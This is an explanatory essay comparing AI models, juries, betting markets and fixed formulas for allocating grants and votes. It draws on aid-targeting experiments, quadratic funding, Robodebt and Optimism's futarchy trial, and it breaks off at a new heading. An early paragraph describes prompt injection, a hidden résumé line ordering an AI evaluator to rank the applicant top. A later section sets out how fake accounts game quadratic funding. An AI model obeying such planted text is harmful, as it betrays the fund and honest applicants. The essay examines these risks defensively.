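# When to let AI systems allocate money or cast votes, compared with juries, markets and fixed rules

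## What it means to delegate an allocation or a vote

Delegation means giving another party the power to decide or vote on one's behalf, not just asking it for advice. Organisations have long delegated to committees, proxies and formulas, and some now delegate to language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. For example, a fund might receive 10,000 applications and have money for 500. A language model would score every application against a prompt, which is a written instruction such as "rate each project from 1 to 10 for its benefit to rural schools", and the fund would pay the top 500. A human jury would divide the applications among its members, who would read, argue and vote. In a betting market, traders would buy and sell contracts that pay out according to how well a project later does on an agreed measure, and the fund would back the 500 projects with the highest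 prices. A fixed formula might rank applicants by income and select the first 500 without anyone reading the applications.

The fund has to make an allocation, a decision about how to divide a limited sum among applicants, projects or people. It could use an AI system, a jury, a market or a fixed rule. Each of these is a mechanism, a procedure that turns information and preferences into a decision.

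| Mechanism | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The text of each case, and a prompt | The model, applying the prompt's criterion | A score, a choice or a vote, often with written reasons |
| Human jury | The text of each case, and whatever the members already know | A panel of people, case by case | A ranking or a verdict |
| Betting market | Traders' money and private knowledge | The traders together, through the price | A price for each option, which serves as a forecast |
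| Fixed rule | A few measured facts about each case | Nobody at the moment of decision; the formula's authors judged beforehand | The same output for the same inputs |

"Human jury" here includes grant committees, reviewers and village meetings. The language model falls between the jury and the fixed rule. A fund can publish its prompt just as it would publish a formula, but applying the prompt to an application still takes judgement, and the same prompt can give different scores on different models. The market needs a measurable result to settle bets, and the 9,500 projects without funding never produce one, so a common design cancels the bets on those projects.

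### Dividing money and casting a vote

People who apply for money have always tried to influence human juries, through polish and well-placed names. With a language model, they can also try prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that a model reading it follows that text instead of its user's instructions. This can work because the model receives both its instructions and the application as text. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) includes a hiring example in which a hidden line in a résumé orders any AI evaluator to put the applicant in the top tier and ignore missing programming skills. The same set of tests also uses best-seller labels and countdown offers attached to products. These contain no commands, so a filter that removes commands would let them through.

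One person can also pose as many to gain extra votes or money, which is called a Sybil attack. For example, a single applicant might file forty proposals under forty names. Reading the proposals more closely is a poor defence because each one may be good, so the fund has to find out who is behind them.

With a vote the difficulty lies elsewhere. A fund wants the same application to get the same score whichever officer runs the software. A good vote depends on whose vote it is. Consider a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation: an online body whose members vote with digital tokens on a shared treasury and rules, deciding for example whether to pay a developer for another year's work. Two members with opposite views on that payment may both delegate to the same model, and they should get opposite votes out of it. If both get the same sensible vote, the model has failed one of them, however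 good its reasons. (Sybil attacks matter less where votes follow tokens, since splitting one holding among ten accounts gains nothing. Where each account has one vote, it gains nine.)

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent with different motives. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, grant that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But an incomplete statement of the objective can still lead them away from what the principal wanted. For a voter, the objective is a description of her own views, which is nearly always incomplete. A member who wrote "spend carefully" has not settled how to vote on an expensive security audit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly focuses on whether agents use their authority as users expect, whereas earlier work examined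 how much authority users hand over.

The two tasks overlap. Many votes are about money, and the author of a proposal has as much reason as any applicant to slip instructions to a voting model. A fund also represents people, its donors or taxpayers, but through one criterion rather than thousands of separate sets of wishes.

### How far the delegation goes

There are intermediate steps between asking for advice and handing over the decision. Engineers have graded these steps for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work. Four steps are enough for allocations and votes.

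At the lowest step, the model summarises each application in a page, and people read the page and decide. Regulators tend not to restrict this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, notes in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that using AI to summarise a meeting will mostly fall outside the rules on automated decisions, because it is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. A summary of a grant application is closer to the decision than that, and a juror who reads only the summary won't know what the model left out.

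One step up, the model recommends a score or a vote, and a person who has the full case decides. Research funders have been wary of going further, at least officially. In the foreword to *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook written after two years of work with 13 funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) state that the title does not mean they favour automated funding decisions.

At the third step, the model decides and a human signs off, so the list of 500 takes effect once an officer approves it. At the fourth, the model allocates the money or casts the vote without anyone's approval.

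The last two steps correspond roughly to the top two of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A fund can restrict a very capable model to writing summaries, or let a mediocre one pay out money unsupervised. Evidence that a model judges applications well is therefore not enough to decide which step it should occupy.

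### When a signature is not a decision

If the officer at the third step signs the model's list every year and never changes a name, the same 500 applicants would get the money with no officer. Measured by outcomes, the fund has fully delegated the allocation to the model.

This need not come from laziness. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss learns what the available projects are worth with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average; *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected gain, before subtracting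 the cost of her own effort, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The second term covers rubber-stamping. A boss who has learned nothing does best to approve what the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. If the boss is the fund's officer, with time to study one file in twenty, *E* = 0.05. If the model always has an informed proposal ready (*e* = 1), it decides 95% of the cases, though the officer signs all of them. Telling the officer to be more careful without allowing more time will not raise *E* much. Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates, who have careers and comforts to look after. A language model has neither, but *α* still drops below 1 whenever the prompt captures the fund's wishes imperfectly.

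Experiments suggest that people defer to AI even when they could check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra effort. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI models with built-in racial preferences, and their choices shifted towards the models' bias. But human review can also change results. In the recruiting data behind *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), AI recommendations alone reached at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, and recruiters' review raised that to 0.791, close to the 0.813 of manual searching. Whether review changes the result seems to depend on the time, effort and attention given to it, which an organisation chart does not show.

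In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders and maintained that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that where a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", producing the score was itself the decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, a rejected borrower could get no explanation, because the agency would not owe one if it had decided nothing and the bank would not have the information to give one.

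The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies a similar test to hiring. Most employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using the tools to make them. In its worked example, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Similarly, an officer at the fund who carefully weighs the model's top 700 and skims the rest has made 700 decisions and delegated 9,300 rejections. Both sets of rules protect individuals, so a grant to a company may fall outside them, but the reasoning still applies. The privacy group EPIC had warned the ICO of this loophole, in which the rules no longer apply because a person is involved, even if that person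 acts solely on the machine's conclusion.

If a record shows no overturned decisions, the officer may have reviewed each one carefully and agreed, or nobody may have looked. The fund can find out which with a spot check, in which a person carefully judges a small sample of decisions and the fund uses those judgements to score or correct the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine for this purpose, and having reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. A spot check on 200 files can be used to estimate the quality of the other 9,800 decisions, but the machine still made those decisions, and the ICO expects real human involvement for every candidate.

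### Errors that many judges share

Asking several models helps offset errors only if the models make different mistakes. Juries work partly this way, with one harsh reader offsetting one lenient reader. A correlated error is a mistake that many decision-makers make together, so adding more decision-makers does not cancel it. For example, five models might all underrate an application because its English is clumsy.

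Language models appear to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not fix the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human crowds typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different tasks.

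Averaging verdicts reduces error less when the judges' errors are correlated. If *n* judges are equally noisy and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, averaging their verdicts leaves a fraction (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single judge's error variance. That fraction is 47% for three people with *r* = 0.2 but 85% for three models with *r* = 0.77, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 77%.

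Shared errors also matter to applicants, who usually count on a second chance with another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or roughly 0.3%. Part of the gap is legitimate, because weak candidates should do badly with every employer. The rest comes from applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way.

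### Six questions for comparing mechanisms

A formula, a jury, a market and a model have so little in common that a comparison needs the same questions for each.

To measure the accuracy of a delegated decision, someone has to supply a standard, such as later results, expert opinion or a spot check. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily their outcomes can be verified, from mathematical proofs, which are easy to check, to open-ended research, which is hard to check. Most grants are closer to open-ended research.

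The cost of delegating a decision includes jurors' time, applicants' time and checking, as well as the more visible computing bill. Tomašev and colleagues think the cost of checking could make human delegates cheaper than AI when the stakes are high.

A method's openness to manipulation depends on how much an applicant or proposer would have to spend to change the result, and on whether anyone would notice.

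A delegate can be judged by how faithful it is to the people it represents. For a vote, this means comparing the delegate's choice with the one the absent person would have made. For an allocation, it means asking whether donors, taxpayers or members would recognise the criterion in the prompt or formula as their own.

Delegation in Tomašev and colleagues' sense transfers responsibility and accountability along with authority. Nobody can dismiss or sue a language model, so some person or body must answer for its decisions. A decision also needs a mandate, which means that the affected people or the law have authorized making it in a certain way. A fund's board may be ready to take the blame for a model's choices even though the fund's donors never agreed to the use of the model.

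Some delegated decisions are easier to undo than others. A fund can rerun a ranking the day before it announces the winners, but it will struggle to recover a grant that the recipient has already spent. The ICO also warns that errors in automated processes can spread quickly to large numbers of people. A badly worded line in a prompt affects all 10,000 files, many more than one juror's bad habit would.

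## Allocation by fixed rules, tested against village meetings

Governments were applying single formulas to millions of people long before language models existed. The most closely studied case is cash aid to poor households. Where most people work informally, governments can't look up their incomes, so many use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts how much a household consumes from things a surveyor can see, such as the roof, the number of children or a motorbike. The main alternative is to ask the neighbours, who may know that a family in a large house has a sick breadwinner and no income.

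Indonesia had reason to doubt its own method, which mixed the two. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06 the national cash programme paid 45% of its money to households that were not poor and missed 47% of poor households. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over the lists of recipients. The government then agreed to a randomised comparison, and *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports the results.

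### Formula, meeting and hybrid

The experiment covered 640 neighbourhoods in three provinces, with an average of 54 households each. The researchers randomly assigned 209 neighbourhoods to the formula, 214 to a village meeting and 217 to a hybrid. Each chosen household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of payments per neighbourhood in advance, so the methods differed only in which households they picked.

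To build each district's formula, the government used existing survey data to estimate how 49 indicators related to consumption per person. The formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption on average. Enumerators then went door to door recording the indicators, and a computer selected the households with the lowest predicted consumption.

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end labelled "poorest" and the other "most well-off". He drew cards with household names in random order and asked the villagers where each belonged relative to those already on the string. About 45% of households attended, and the ranking took 1.7 hours on average. Nobody in the room knew how many households would be paid, so they could not aim for the cut-off. The hybrid began with the same meeting. Enumerators then visited the households ranked poorest, one and a half times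 as many as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them were paid.

Before any of this, an independent firm had measured the consumption of about 5,750 households. The researchers counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, got nothing, or a household consuming more than that got paid.

| Outcome | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
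|---|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Rank correlation with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Rank correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including villagers' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

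The formula was the most accurate by the government's measure, but its margin of three percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. All the methods beat a lottery with the same number of payments, which would have misclassified about 44% of households, though even the formula missed 52% of the poor. The meetings' extra errors mostly involved households just above the poverty line, and among the very poorest the meetings did at least as well as the formula. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment of 100,000 rupiah, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with meetings, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

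Fixing the number of payments in each village put the formula at a disadvantage. The formula scores all households on one scale, while villagers can rank their neighbors but cannot tell whether their village is poorer than the next. If the experiment had used the formula's scale to move payments between villages, the formula's lead would have grown to six points.

Villagers preferred the meetings. Shown the final list, they wanted on average to add 0.9 households and remove 0.4 after a meeting, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 after the formula. Personal participation does not seem to explain this, because villagers were just as satisfied where only a handful of leaders had met. They may have valued knowing that the decision was local, or they may have agreed more with the names. The hybrid cost the most, was no more accurate than the meeting, and left households about as dissatisfied as the formula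 did.

### Why the village and the formula disagreed

People usually worry that local leaders will use village meetings to steer benefits to their families and friends, a problem known as elite capture. To test for it, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. This did not change the error rate. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be on the list after an open meeting than under the formula, whatever their actual consumption.

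Fatigue explains some of the meetings' errors. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons, and because the cards came up in random order, the researchers could compare early and late decisions. Villagers placed the first households more accurately than the formula did, but their error rate rose by roughly five to ten points later in the meeting.

Most of the disagreement, however, came from different ideas of poverty. The villagers' private rankings of one another predicted consumption even after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula, so they did not lack information, but they also considered things other than consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked widows as poorer and well-connected families as richer, presumably because such families can get help in a bad month. They also ranked large households as richer, on the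 reasonable view that people who live together can share things such as a kitchen. The meetings' lists also matched people's assessments of their own poverty better than the formula's did.

An error rate measured against consumption therefore counts some deliberate choices as mistakes. If a village puts a widow ahead of a slightly poorer couple with two incomes, that counts as an error under the government's measure, though the villagers might well defend it. Which mechanism is more accurate depends partly on who has the authority to define "poor", and the experiment could not settle that.

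### Replications in Indonesia, Niger and Bangladesh

A $3 payment gives elites little reason to interfere, so the absence of capture might not hold for larger sums. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), by much of the same team, tested this in a programme worth almost $1,000 per household over six years and again found no favouritism in the experiment. In older Indonesian programmes, though, holders of formal office and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to benefit than others with the same consumption. Because these families were only 9% richer than average, removing their advantage would have raised the programmes' estimated welfare gains by only about half a percentage point. Collecting better data for the formula would have raised them by more than 20 times as much.

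*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) compared the original experiment with that larger one and with a national programme in which village governments chose over 8 million households for aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. In all three, the villages favoured poorer households and gave extra weight to widows. The households they chose were 6%, 10% and 13% richer, respectively, than those a formula with fresh data would have picked. The meetings had changed, which limits the comparison. In the larger experiment villagers edited a list that the formula had started, and the national programme used committees appointed by village heads, with no outside facilitator.

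The results from Niger are less favourable to meetings. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula for food insecurity. Households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15% less than those chosen by the community. Average satisfaction was the same for every method, but people who received nothing were more willing to see either formula used again than community selection. They had some reason to distrust community selection. Each village had three committees that ranked households separately, and on two of these committees, members' own households were 14 to 20 percentage points more likely to be selected than equally poor neighbours. Averaging the three rankings reduced this advantage to about 8 points because each committee favoured different people.

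*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in southern Bangladesh: a formula (the proxy means test), community meetings, and a machine-learning model that predicted consumption from 1,578 statistics about each household's mobile phone use. The formula found 52% of these households, the phone model 32% and the meetings 26%, while random choice would have found 21%. The formula had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to fresh data from the same area. But it also matched people's own view of their wealth better than the meetings did, so a different idea of poverty does not explain the meetings' poor result. Neighbours' private ratings tracked consumption about twice as closely as the public ranking, so the public ranking may have left out some of what people knew.

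The phone model's advantage is its low cost. Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, those where door-to-door surveys would use too much of a small budget.

Researchers also disagree about what neighbours know. In theory, villagers should notice a failed harvest or an illness that a formula based on roofs and motorbikes misses. Premand and Schnitzer found a modest effect of this kind. As a household's reported shocks rose by one standard deviation, the formula became 5 points more likely than the community to exclude it wrongly. But *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) reports an experiment in Central Java that found little evidence that neighbours' information reflects recent shocks better. Participants mostly judged overall wealth.

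Taken together, the experiments support the formula on consumption, by a margin that ranges from slight in Indonesia to large in Bangladesh. Meetings increased satisfaction in both Indonesian experiments but not in Niger, so an official elsewhere could not count on that gain.

### Quadratic funding and the price of a fake donor

A household cannot easily change its roof before the surveyor arrives. Other rules use inputs that people can change in minutes, and quadratic funding is an example. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for projects that benefit many people at once, such as free software, to which people give too little because each donor receives only a small part of the benefit. A sponsor provides a matching pool, and a project with donations *c*₁ to *c*ₙ receives in total

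(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one donor gives $100, the total is (√100)² = $100, so there is no match. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which the donors pay $100 and the pool pays $9,900. The formula uses broad support as evidence of public benefit, and under standard economic assumptions it leads to the ideal amount of funding.

It also has to assume that 100 accounts are 100 people. If one person splits $100 over 100 accounts, the formula again yields $10,000, with $9,900 from the pool. In general, splitting *D* dollars evenly over *n* accounts gives

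(*n* × √(*D*/*n*))² = *nD*

so the match is (*n* − 1)*D*, and each additional fake account adds another *D*. An attacker who runs the project also gets the original donation back.

Real pools are limited, which reduces what an attacker can gain. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that adopted the method soon after its publication, usually distributes between $50,000 and $200,000 per round, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025). When the matches add up to more than the pool holds, projects receive only a share of them. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) analyses this case. If the pool holds $100,000, honest projects have earned matches of $400,000 under the formula, and the platform scales all matches down equally, the attacker's $9,900 shrinks to about $2,400. That is still 24 times the $100 stake, and the honest projects lose exactly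 that amount. If the attacker instead spreads $1,000 over the same 100 accounts, the payout is almost $20,000.

Gitcoin staff vet projects by hand before a round. This makes it harder to invent a project just to collect the match, but it does not stop a genuine project from inflating its support. Donors can show that they are distinct people through Gitcoin Passport, which collects credentials from other services. Gitcoin has also used versions of the formula that reduce the match when the same accounts keep backing the same projects.

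It is hard to tell how well these defences work, because a count of blocked accounts leaves out the ones that got through. In the example with the $1,000 stake, each fake account brings in about $200, so an identity check deters the attacker only if passing it falsely costs more than that. No identity check will catch 100 real people whom a project has paid to donate $1 each. Discounting repeated joint donations helps somewhat against such a group, but it also penalises real communities whose members like the same projects. The method of equal shares, which some cities use to divide budgets by vote, also depends on verifying identity, as does any formula that rewards the number of supporters.

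### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without anyone gaming it. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid social security benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded annual income. Where fortnightly records were missing, the system divided the income evenly over the period.

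Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She earns 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 and truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The system averages her income over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 each time and bills her for 13 × $425 = $5,525, although she owes nothing.

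Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages all year, so a trial on such people would have found no fault. It goes wrong for people whose work comes and goes, who are also the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year. These errors do not cancel out over many cases, because when people earn more while off benefits, averaging always overstates their income for the fortnights they were on them.

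In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The scheme also removed most of the human checks that had preceded debt notices and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) recounts that some went without food and some took their own lives.

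Compensation has taken much longer than the billing did. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of 112 million Australian dollars and declarations that some of the government's decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. That settlement came before the Royal Commission's evidence, and the claimants appealed. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement that adds $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. Those who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will start only in mid-2028. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

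### Where fixed rules work and where they fail

Rules are consistent, whereas expert grant reviewers often disagree about the same application. Anyone who has the formula can predict its results and test it for bias before it affects anyone. Appeals can also be simple. A household that disputes its proxy means score needs only to show that the enumerator recorded an error, such as a motorbike it does not own, and a clerk can recalculate the score in seconds.

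These advantages depend on how an agency runs the rule. Sumarto and colleagues note that proxy means tests are complex and often secret, so a rejected family has nothing to check. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, but appealing was hard because the recipient had to supply the evidence. An appeal against a wrong input also doesn't help someone who objects to the formula itself.

Fixed rules can't account for anything the survey leaves out, such as a recent illness, and each added question makes the survey more expensive. People could make exceptions for such cases, but the Indonesian hybrid shows that combining two methods can lose the benefits of both. Alatas and colleagues suggest reversing the order, using the formula to select households first and then letting the village add very poor ones that the formula left out.

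People also game rules when their data is collected. If a formula is published, citizens can inspect it, but they can also see which answers would get them money. Camacho and Conover's 2011 research on Colombia, which Alatas and colleagues cite, found that manipulation of a poverty score grew over time. Secrecy only delays this, since applicants can compare results and work out what counts. It is better to choose inputs that cost more to fake than the benefit is worth. A concrete floor is a suitable input for a $3 payment because faking it would cost more than $3, but an unverified email address is too easy to fake when the benefit is a $200 match.

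A fixed rule repeats the same mistake in every case it applies to, as Robodebt's averaging did for everyone with uneven earnings and no fortnightly records. This uniformity also makes the mistake easy to find. If one debt in five is wrong, a check of 20 randomly chosen files will find at least one error 99% of the time, provided that the checker compares them with actual payslips instead of repeating the system's calculation.

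## Betting markets that choose grants: the Optimism trial

A betting market can use information that a fixed rule's designers never thought to measure, because it pays anyone who predicts results better than the current price does. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that in 1996 he first proposed using such markets to make decisions. He calls the idea futarchy when it is used as a form of government, and his slogan for it is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Under the plan in his short manifesto, *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

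### How a market makes a decision

Suppose a fund is deciding whether to pay for a tutoring programme in one town.

1. The fund's members vote on a metric, such as the percentage of pupils who pass their exams next year.
2. The fund opens two markets. In the first, a contract pays $1 for each percentage point of the pass rate if the fund pays for the programme. In the second, it pays the same if the fund does not.
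3. After a week of trading, the fund compares the prices. If the "funded" contract costs $64 and the "not funded" contract $61, traders expect a gain of three points, and the fund pays for the programme.
4. The fund cancels every bet in the "not funded" market and returns the money. A year later it settles the other market. If 66% of pupils pass, someone who bought at $64 gains $2. If 60% pass, she loses $4.

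A teacher who knows that the tutors are poor can bet against the programme at $64 and profit if she is right, without having to persuade a committee. The members still choose the goal, although *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a few people may set a market's terms even when members approve them in a routine vote.

### The market against the Grants Council

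Optimism is an online organisation that governs a family of blockchains known as the Superchain. Its Grants Council, a human committee, normally chooses which projects receive growth grants. In 2025 a market and the Council each picked five projects from the same 22 candidates. Each grant was 100,000 OP, Optimism's token, for a total of one million OP. If both picked the same project, it received only one grant, and the other went to the Council's next choice. The organisers published a retrospective, *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*.

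The metric was total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets that users have deposited with a project. Forecasters estimated how much each project's TVL on the Superchain would grow between 20 March and 12 June 2025 if it received a grant. They bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest average estimates over the last 24 hours of trading won grants.

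Forecasters traded with play money, of which newcomers received 50 tokens and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. The 30 best forecasters shared 10,000 OP in prizes, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025). After removing 4,122 suspected bots, the organisers counted 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades.

| Project | Market's forecast of TVL growth | Market's rank | Council's rank |
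|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The market's top five gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the Council's top five. Most of that lead came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the Council's top five by one point. The market's picks included the two best performers but also the worst project that either side chose, while the Council's picks performed closer to the middle. Because the two lists differed by only three projects, one lucky pick could decide the comparison.

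The market's forecasts were poor. Its forecasts for its five winners added up to about $239 million of growth, but a Council member put their actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, ended with no TVL on the Superchain. Some people had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which counted, with deposits of its token elsewhere, which did not.

The organisers suspect that play money was to blame, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating. But Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, cites his own experiment from more than 20 years ago as proof that markets can work without real stakes. The starting price probably mattered too. Every market opened at $50 million, and the top ten all finished between $37 million and $59 million. Betting against these prices was very profitable. The winning forecaster turned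 50 play tokens into a profit of 395, presumably by buying DOWN tokens. Before the trial, the organisers had argued that errors would attract traders who corrected them. Some came, but too few to bring prices anywhere near the results.

The Council member also objected to the comparison because the Council had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet, with no account of how each project would use a grant. The member suggested that a random selection from the list might have been a better control. The organisers replied that the Council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, the trial compared the market with a jury that had not read proper applications.

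### Growth that would have come anyway

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also tests whether the grants caused the growth, using the projects that finished fifth and sixth in the market. Their prices were almost identical, at 0.41237 and 0.41201, so a difference in their later growth might show what a grant does. Across all the projects, those with market grants grew more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. The test was also weak, partly because the sixth project, Silo, received the same sum from the Council.

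The market's question made this outcome likely, because forecasters estimated growth with a grant but never without one. A project that would gain $50 million with or without a grant would rank above one that would gain $20 million only if it received the grant. One participant wrote on Optimism's forum that he felt he was betting on whole projects rather than on what they would do with the money. He thought this favoured mature projects, which may need a grant least.

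### A conditional price and a causal effect

Critics argue that adding a second market on growth without the grant, as in the tutoring example, is not enough. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this argument in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight revived it in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A conditional price estimates what will happen if the fund turns out to choose an option, which can differ from what the choice itself will cause.

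Take a metric *M* that is 10 in good times and 0 in bad times. Funding has no effect on it, but the board funds projects only in good times. Traders who know this will pay 10 for the "funded" contract, because it counts only when times are good, and 0 for the "not funded" contract. The market shows a gain from funding of

E[*M* | funded] − E[*M* | not funded] = 10 − 0 = 10

If good times have probability *p*, the true effect is

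E[*M* | do(funded)] − E[*M* | do(not funded)] = 10*p* − 10*p* = 0

where "do" means that someone imposes the choice regardless of the times. The traders have made no mistake and would lose money at any other prices. The error comes from reading the difference between the prices as the effect of the grant.

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. He says it arises only if information that may influence the decision can come out after traders set prices. In the example, the board must learn something about the times that was not in the prices. If it follows the prices, and nobody yet knows what the times will be, traders can infer nothing about them from its choice. With *p* = ½, both contracts then trade at 5 and the false gain disappears. If everyone already knows that times are good, both trade at 10.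 Hanson's defenders therefore want to put the market in charge, or at least let the deciders trade so that prices reflect what they know. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes that this is enough.

Dynomight also thinks the problem remains when the market decides, because traders expect other traders to learn things before it closes. In one example, a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. A trader may sensibly pay more for B, because other traders may discover which way it lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, they will bid it up and he wins. If it always lands tails, they will bid it down, and he gets his money back because B isn't flipped.

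One reader answered that this reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid would cause B to be flipped, since he would then hold an ordinary 59% bet and should pay at most 59 cents. On that view, prices for options unlikely to win are unreliable, but the market may still rank the best option first. Dynomight replied that nobody has stated the assumptions under which this would hold, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several.

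Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) proposed fixing this with random decisions. The fund commits to deciding some cases by lot and settles only the bets on those cases. In the rest, it follows the prices and cancels the bets. A lottery funds projects as often in bad times as in good, so both contracts in the example would trade at 10*p*. The drawback is that the fund will sometimes choose an option that traders rated worse. Traders also earn less. If the fund decides one case in 20 by lot, a trader who spots a $100 pricing mistake can expect to make at most $5 from it. A fund could accept these drawbacks for small grants of similar merit, but few company boards would decide by lot whether to dismiss a chief executive.

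### Markets with real money

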